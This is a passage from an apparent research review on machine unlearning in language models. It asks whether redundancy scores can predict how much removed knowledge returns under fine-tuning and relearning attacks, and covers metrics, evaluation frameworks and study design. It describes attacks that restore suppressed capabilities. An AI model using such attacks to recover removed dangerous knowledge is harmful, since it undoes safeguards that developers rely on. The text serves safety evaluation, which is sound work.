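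| Methods | Change on forget set | Change on general text | Accuracy regained (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATU, RSV, Obliviate | under 0.1% | under 1% | −0.2 to 0.6 |
| RMU, Adaptive-RMU, NPO, SimNPO, DPO | 6.1% to 7.6% | 0.2% to 2.2% | 5.9 to 30.2 |
| Gradient ascent, GradDiff, LoKU+FILA | 2.8% to 14.2% | 11.4% to 15.3% | 0.0 to 1.2 |

The methods in the first row lowered accuracy on the forget set by less than 1% of its original value, so their models had almost nothing to recover. Their low recovery reflects failed unlearning rather than lasting removal. The models in the third row had collapsed, like those in Xu and colleagues' irreversible runs.

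That leaves five models that unlearning changed without destroying, and even their recoveries seem to depend mostly on how much they had forgotten. RMU cut accuracy on the forget set by 48% of its original value and Adaptive-RMU by 54%. If the original model scored about 60%, these are losses of 29 and 32 points, and the attack restored 27 and 30 of them, more than nine tenths of each loss. DPO produced the largest change of the five on the forget set but cut accuracy by only 9%, or between 5 and 6 points, so the model had little to regain. Xiao and colleagues warn that raw gains are hard to interpret when models start from different accuracies. They compared models that had forgotten equally, but nobody seems to have done the same for this score.

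The two results also concern different kinds of change. The depth score measures how far the unlearned model has moved towards a retain-only model, while ΔCoFi measures how much the sensitivities have changed in any direction. Ataee and Triantafillou acknowledge that removal, suppression or rerouting could each produce such a change. A method that strongly blocks the output could therefore score high on ΔCoFi and low on depth, and the model would then recover much of the capability. Xu and colleagues describe a similar case, in which small changes to weights near the output disrupt a model's answers without altering the structure of its internal features.

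Of the 11 models, three forgot almost nothing, so they had little to recover, and three collapsed and could not recover. The positive correlation mainly separates these six from the models that had something to recover and still could, so it doesn't show that deeper removal is easier to reverse. The separation is useful when checking an attack, since low recovery can come from a model that forgot little or from one that collapsed.

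### Redundancy between two models

One post-unlearning score explicitly measures redundancy, but between two models instead of between pathways in one. Goel and colleagues apply partial information decomposition to the original model's final-layer activations $B$ and the unlearned model's activations $U$ on the same text. The target $Y$ is whether the text belongs to the forget set. With one logistic-regression probe for each model, they estimate the redundant information as

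$$I_\cap = H(Y) - \min_{f_1,f_2}\tfrac12\big[H_{f_1}(Y|B) + H_{f_2}(Y|U)\big]$$

subject to the probes $f_1$ and $f_2$ making the same predictions. $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about membership before looking at the activations, at most one bit, and the terms in brackets are the probes' prediction losses. Goel and colleagues call the result residual knowledge. What only the original model's activations reveal is unlearned knowledge.

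On TOFU with an 8-billion-weight Llama model, estimated residual knowledge was 0.41 bits after gradient ascent, 0.26 after NPO, 0.08 after RMU, and 0.002 in a retain-only model. By definition, residual and unlearned knowledge add up to the total information about membership in the original model's activations, so the sum should be the same for every unlearning method. The estimates add up to 0.63 bits after gradient ascent and 0.89 after RMU, so they can't all be accurate.

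Goel and colleagues report that more residual knowledge is associated with greater vulnerability to attack. Across three model families, the figures linking the two are 0.60 to 0.71 for fine-tuning attacks and 0.45 to 0.56 for attacks that delete a direction from the activations. A standard test for whether a text was in the training data gave lower figures, 0.39 to 0.51 and 0.24 to 0.44 respectively. Goel and colleagues call these numbers correlations but describe them as coefficients from a regression that estimates residual knowledge from attack success. A forecast would estimate attack success from residual knowledge, and regression coefficients aren't directly comparable with the rank correlations for the other scores.

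The audit rates RMU as the best of five methods in all three families, which also conflicts with other evidence. RMU models had a median J-Access of 0.88 in Song and colleagues' data and recovered the most in Chen and colleagues' experiments. Different settings may explain part of the conflict, since Song and colleagues found both very deep and very shallow RMU models. Another possible reason is that RMU is designed to scramble activations on forget-set text, which could make a linear probe fail without removing the knowledge, as Kaleem's results on RMU suggest.

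Goel and colleagues also turn the two probes into a risk score for individual questions. If $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the probabilities that the probes for the original and unlearned models assign to forget-set membership, the score is

$$\tfrac12(p_1+p_2)\,(1-|p_1-p_2|)$$

Probabilities of 0.92 and 0.85 give 0.82, while 0.95 and 0.17 give 0.12. Having an RMU model decline the high-risk questions raised its TOFU forgetting score from 0.72 to 0.83. The experiment didn't test whether answers to those questions were the ones that returned under attack. J-Access failed to make that kind of prediction.

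Even a perfect version of the audit wouldn't reveal how many pathways the original model had. Suppose it stored one fact in a single pathway and another in five. If unlearning changed nothing inside the model, both facts could show the same high redundancy between the original and unlearned models. If unlearning instead destroyed four of the five pathways, the remaining one might still carry all the information, and the estimate might not change. High residual knowledge means only that the unlearned model kept what the original had.

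## What would a redundancy score have to show to be trusted as a predictor?

Nobody seems to have compared a model's redundancy score before a capability is removed with the capability's later recovery, so someone still has to design that test. OpenUnlearning, a framework from Dorna and colleagues, is a starting point because it tests the metrics researchers use to judge unlearning.

### The existing standard

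Dorna and colleagues require a metric to be faithful, meaning that it scores models that contain the forget set's knowledge higher than models that don't. They trained 60 versions of a 1-billion-weight Llama model. Half of them learned facts about 20 TOFU authors, some models from the original answers and others from paraphrases or biographies. The other 30 were trained on only the retain set, or on the retain set plus wrong answers or biographies of real celebrities. This variety makes it harder for a metric to succeed just by detecting a style of training text. Faithfulness is the metric's AUROC for separating the two groups of models.

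A metric must also be robust, so that its verdict holds when someone disturbs an unlearned model. One disturbance is quantisation, which stores each weight with only 4 bits and adds no knowledge. The other is a relearning attack of one pass over the forget set. For the attack, the robustness score is

$$R = \min\!\left(\frac{\text{metric's rise in the retain-only model}}{\text{metric's rise in the unlearned model}},\ 1\right)$$

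If the metric rises by 0.1 in the retain-only model and by 0.4 in the unlearned one, $R$ is 0.25, which suggests the metric had missed surviving knowledge. Dorna and colleagues used about 400 models from eight unlearning methods. They excluded models that had lost more than 20% of their utility and models that the metric didn't classify as unlearned.

Lee, Kim and Jo found that these formulas reward a metric for falling, even when it falls because the model is damaged. If word overlap drops from 0.4 to 0.2 after quantisation, the original formula gives a perfect 1. Their version penalises change in either direction:

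$$Q = 1 - \frac{|m'-m|}{|m'|+|m|}$$

where $m$ and $m'$ are the values before and after. The same drop now scores 0.67. They changed the relearning formula in the same way and retested the metrics on 150 models. In the table, the overall score is a harmonic mean, which is low if any of its parts is low.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantisation | Relearning | Overall | Overall, revised formulas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
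| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 | 0.54 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE) | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.46 |
| Membership test (Min-K) | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.77 |

The truth ratio measures how strongly a model prefers a correct answer to a false one. It is the most faithful metric here but performs worst under relearning. Both results are possible because each of the 60 models in the faithfulness test either learned the facts normally or never saw them, so the test includes no models whose knowledge was suppressed.

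CKA did far worse than any of these. When Lee, Kim and Jo used it to compare unlearned models with a retain-only model, it scored 0.65 for faithfulness and 0.01 for relearning. Comparing two layers of one model is a different use, but the result is still a reason to distrust a redundancy score built on similarity. *Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) has since adopted both kinds of test for models that process images as well as text.

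These tests can't evaluate a redundancy score as they stand. The 60 models differ in whether they know the facts, not in how many pathways they have. The 400 unlearned models all have the same forget set of 20 authors and apparently started from the same original model. A redundancy score for that set in the original model would be identical for all 400, so it couldn't correlate with recovery. Researchers could still compare individual facts within the forget set, but J-Access failed to predict anything at that level.

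### A study of many capabilities

The sample therefore has to consist of capabilities. A reasonable study would go like this:

1. Write down the whole score in advance, including the prompts, the type of ablation, the rule for choosing which components to ablate first, and the direction of the prediction. Fix the attack budget and the threshold for success at the same time.
2. Choose a hundred or more capabilities in several model families, and score each one in the untouched model.
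3. Suppress each capability with methods that work differently, such as NPO, RMU, pruning and directional ablation, and stop each method at the same level of forgetting.
4. Attack every altered model and its retain-only counterpart with the same data and number of steps, and test them on facts that the attack didn't use.
5. Predict recovery for capabilities, methods and model families that played no part in developing the score.

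Some of the capabilities would have to be planted facts, since true retain-only models rarely exist for pretrained knowledge. Some runs will never reach the agreed level of forgetting, and these should count as a separate outcome, because excluding them could remove the most redundant capabilities from the sample.

Song and colleagues provide a precedent for the first step. They fixed their attack rules and success criteria beforehand, and for predictions about individual facts they also fixed the direction of the score. The score with a fixed direction did no better than guessing. A version apparently without a fixed direction reached an AUROC of 0.555, which is still poor, but someone could have reported it as a small success.

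The fifth step matters because a score can predict well just by tracking what kind of model it was measured on. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019) faced this problem in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, which asked a similar question about which measurements on a trained network predict how much worse it does on new data than on its training data. They trained more than 10,000 image classifiers, varied seven training choices such as depth and learning rate, and tested over 40 measures. They also stopped training at a fixed loss, much as an unlearning study should stop at a fixed level of forgetting.

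Jiang and colleagues considered an imaginary measure that tracks only a network's depth and is otherwise random. Across all their networks, its rank correlation with the outcome would be 0.362. When they compared only networks that differed in a single training choice and averaged the results, the correlation fell to 0.11. A redundancy score could similarly seem predictive just because it separates Llama from Qwen, or national capitals from telephone numbers. It should therefore be tested both across all cases and within such groups, with more weight given to the results within groups. Several established measures failed in their study, and many of those based on the size of the weights correlated with the outcome in the opposite direction to the one expected.

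### Simpler explanations to beat

A new score is only worth computing if it adds something to what researchers can already measure. Memorisation is probably the most serious competitor. *Sharpness-Aware Machine Unlearning* (2025) uses this definition for a training example $i$:

$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{correct after training with } i] - \Pr[\text{correct after training without } i]$$

If models are right 95% of the time with the example and 30% without it, the score is 0.65. If the score is near zero, the model would get the example right anyway, so there is little to remove. *Towards Mitigating Excessive Forgetting in LLM Unlearning via Entanglement-Guidance with Proxy Constraint* (2025) reports that Zhao and colleagues found unlearning worked better on weakly memorised examples than on strongly memorised ones. Krishnan and colleagues cite similar evidence for text that language models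 had memorised word for word. Calculating the score exactly requires training many models, but for planted facts a researcher could approximate it by comparing the original model with one trained only on the retained data, using unfamiliar wordings.

Training frequency is the next baseline. It is hard to separate from redundancy because frequent facts are likely to be both better memorised and more redundant. The other baselines are entanglement with the retain set, the size of the capability (how many facts and how much text) and how much forgetting the unlearning achieved. A developer can't know the last of these before unlearning, so the analysis should be run with and without it.

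Other scores for the original model are alternatives to a redundancy score, such as Cheng and colleagues' circuit score and Memory Removal Difficulty, from *A Neuro-inspired Interpretation of Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2025). Computing Memory Removal Difficulty requires only small changes to the weights, with no circuits or list of primary heads. If it predicts recovery as well as a redundancy score does, there is little reason to look for pathways.

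### Two tests of added value

Partial correlation measures how closely two quantities are related after removing what a third can explain. For redundancy $x$, recovery $y$ and memorisation $z$,

$$r_{xy\cdot z} = \frac{r_{xy} - r_{xz}\,r_{yz}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{xz}^2)(1-r_{yz}^2)}}$$

Suppose redundancy correlates with recovery at 0.45, and memorisation correlates with each of them at 0.6. The partial correlation between redundancy and recovery, controlling for memorisation, is (0.45 − 0.36)/0.64, or 0.14, so memorisation would account for most of the apparent effect of redundancy.

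This correction works only as well as the measurement of memorisation. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 summer days on which heat drives both ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Sales and deaths correlated at 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduced the correlation to −0.02, as it should. Controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, a noisy substitute, reduced it only to 0.33, which was still highly significant. The false effect was significant in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

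Estimating memorisation from one or two prompts per fact gives a noisy measure, like those heat ratings. The redundancy score could then appear to add information only because it is a second noisy measure of memorisation. More data makes this error more likely. In one of Westfall and Yarkoni's settings with 30 observations, the rate of false findings was 12% instead of the nominal 5%. With 30,000 observations, it was 76%, even though the underlying correlations were much weaker. The remedy is to measure each baseline in several ways, estimate how noisy the measurements are, and use a statistical model that allows for the noise.

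The other test measures how much the redundancy score improves accuracy on held-out data. The researcher fits one model to the baselines and another to the baselines plus the score, then compares their predictions on that data. Song and colleagues did this for J-Access and kept all the facts from each checkpoint on the same side of the split. A redundancy study needs stricter splits. If facts about the same author, or the same fact unlearned by two methods, fall on both sides, the test will overstate how well the score works on a new problem.

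Held-out gain is the more useful test for a developer, who may not care whether a helpful score measures redundancy or is just a good measure of memorisation. But it doesn't show what causes recovery.

### How much thirty checkpoints can show

Suppose a study reports a correlation of 0.45 from 30 independent checkpoints. To find the uncertainty, convert the correlation to a scale on which its error is roughly normal:

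$$z = \tfrac12\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{standard error} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

Here $z$ is 0.485 and its standard error is 0.192, so the 95% interval is 0.485 ± 1.96 × 0.192, or 0.108 to 0.862. This converts back to a correlation between about 0.11 and 0.70, which means the score might explain anywhere from about 1% to nearly half of the variation in recovery.

Real checkpoints are seldom independent. The 30 models in Chen and colleagues' test came from five methods, six models each. Checkpoints from one method tend to have similar scores and similar recoveries, so each additional one tells us less. A rough correction is

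$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\,\rho_x\rho_y}$$

where $m$ is the number of checkpoints per method, and $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ are the correlations between two checkpoints of the same method in score and in recovery. If these are 0.8 and 0.6, the 30 checkpoints are worth about 9. A correlation of 0.45 then has an interval from about −0.31 to 0.86, which includes no relationship at all. Sharing a base model reduces the number further.

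Making more checkpoints hardly helps. With 60 from each of the five methods, or 300 in total, the effective number is still about 10. The study needs more methods and more base models. If the score is measured on the original model, it also needs more capabilities, because all checkpoints that forget the same capability from the same original model have the same redundancy score, so $\rho_x$ is 1 within that group. With a correlation of 0.45, it would take about 130 independent capabilities to put the lower end of the interval above 0.3.

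The problem is familiar from ordinary testing of language models. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, cites calculations in which accounting for repeated answers to the same question more than triples the usual standard errors.

### Changing redundancy on purpose

A score that passes these tests might still be tracking some other property that makes knowledge return. If redundancy itself affects recovery, changing the number of pathways should change recovery.

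An extended version of LACUNA could supply the models. Researchers would randomly assign each planted fact to one, two or four groups of weights, and train each group to produce the answer without the others. For a further set of facts, four groups would always train together. These facts would be spread over as many weights as those trained in four independent groups, but need not be redundant. If both kinds came back equally readily after removal, spread would be a better explanation than redundancy.

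Before any unlearning, the researchers would confirm the number of pathways by ablation. A fact with four working pathways should survive the loss of any three and disappear when all four are removed. The check with all four removed is easy to skip, but Coalson and Hong's model would have failed it.

Varying only the number of pathways will be difficult, because a fact with four pathways has probably had more training and may be recalled more confidently. Extra training could bring single-pathway facts to the same confidence, but then they would have had more repetitions per pathway. One version of the experiment could match facts for confidence and another for repetitions, and an effect that appeared in both would be convincing. The experiment also needs to measure overlap with retained facts in every condition, because confining knowledge to particular weights can change that overlap, as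 it did in Wybitul and colleagues' six models.

The hypothesis predicts that, among models that have forgotten a capability equally, recovery will increase with the number of pathways (one, two or four) if the removal method reaches only some of them. If the method erases all of them, recovery should not depend on their number. If recovery increases with the number of pathways under both methods, missed pathways aren't the cause. If it increases under neither, that result would count against the hypothesis, even if redundancy and recovery are correlated in ordinary models.

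A safer test would vary the number of pathways across whole models as well as across facts within one model. Comparing only facts within one model could miss a real effect if, as Qian and colleagues suggest, a single block suppresses the whole forget set.

### Ways to get a misleading result

A badly damaged model can look as if a capability was successfully removed. In one comparison, Chen and colleagues deleted the largest 3% of the MLP weights in a 1-billion-weight Llama model. The model could then complete less of the forgotten answers than a retain-only model (an extraction strength of 0.033 against 0.060), and fine-tuning on the retain set didn't change this. But its utility was zero. A limit on lost utility excludes such models. Testing whether each attacked model can learn unrelated new facts would also help, because failure to relearn the old ones is weak evidence of removal if the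 model can't learn anything.

Excluding collapsed models also creates a bias. If redundant capabilities take more training to suppress, that training will collapse more models, and most of the exclusions will be highly redundant cases, which the study is meant to test. The study should report how many models it excluded at each level of redundancy.

Weak attacks make every removal method look effective. After RMU, the forgotten answers had an extraction strength of 0.05 in Chen and colleagues' 3-billion-weight Llama model. Attacking with the retain set raised it to 0.12, and attacking with the forget set raised it to 0.14. Attacking with both raised it to 0.76, compared with 0.08 for a retain-only model. A study using only one of the milder attacks would have found little recovery to predict, and any correlation would have come mainly from noise. One safeguard is to include models whose knowledge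 is certainly intact, such as Kaleem's frozen-layer models, and to strengthen the attack until it recovers that knowledge.

The score may also miss backups. In GPT-2 Small, researchers can check it against the documented name-movers. For other capabilities, they can ablate everything the score identified and see how much of the capability is left. If a lot remains, the score has undercounted the backups, and a low score isn't good evidence that the capability will stay removed.

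A score can stop working once developers train models to improve it, as J-Access did. Someone could lower a redundancy score by removing backups, or by making the backups respond only to fine-tuning and not to a trial ablation. The study should therefore include models trained to score low and test whether they recover less. This test is informative mainly if they don't. Jiang and colleagues point out that adding a measure to the training objective can make training harder in other ways, so neither a good nor a bad outcome clearly shows the measure's own effect.

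### Different uses need different evidence

To rank unlearning methods, a score only has to put them in the right order for a given capability. A redundancy score could do this only when combined with an estimate of how many pathways each method reaches, and the combination would need testing on new methods. Researchers would also first have to decide which outcome the ranking should predict. In Dorna and colleagues' comparison of eight methods, GradDiff came last with an overall score of 0.009 when the ranking included privacy, and first with 0.87 when it didn't. Privacy here means how closely the results of membership tests on the model match those on a model trained only on the retained data.

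Setting an attack budget requires a prediction in concrete units, such as the number of fine-tuning steps before half the knowledge returns. If the score gives a 90% range, the measured results for about 90% of new capabilities should fall inside it. Errors are tolerable as long as they mostly just waste computing time. A high score could justify a longer attack, but a low one shouldn't shorten the attack below a fixed minimum until the score has a long record of accurate predictions.

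A claim that a capability is absent needs much more evidence. A score from the original model can't establish it, because the score doesn't measure anything about the removal. At most, low redundancy could make a failed attack somewhat stronger evidence that the capability is gone. Lee, Kim and Jo warn that even their score, which is measured after unlearning, could create a false sense of security if developers treat it as a guarantee.

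The base rate matters as much as accuracy here. For example, a developer might check 1,000 capabilities after unlearning, using a test that flags 90% of suppressed capabilities and clears 90% of removed ones.

| | 20% only suppressed | 80% only suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Suppressed capabilities wrongly cleared | 20 | 80 |
| Removed capabilities correctly cleared | 720 | 180 |
| Share of cleared capabilities that could return | 2.7% | 31% |

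The test is equally accurate in both columns, but in the second, nearly a third of its predictions that a capability will stay removed are wrong. The second column may be closer to current practice, since Song and colleagues found that supposedly forgotten names were still accessible in most of the public unlearned models they audited.

To get false reassurance down to 1% in that column while still clearing 90% of the removed capabilities, the test could miss only about 0.23% of the suppressed ones. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would take roughly 1,300 independent suppressed capabilities with no misses. The result would apply only to capabilities, methods and attackers like those in the study.
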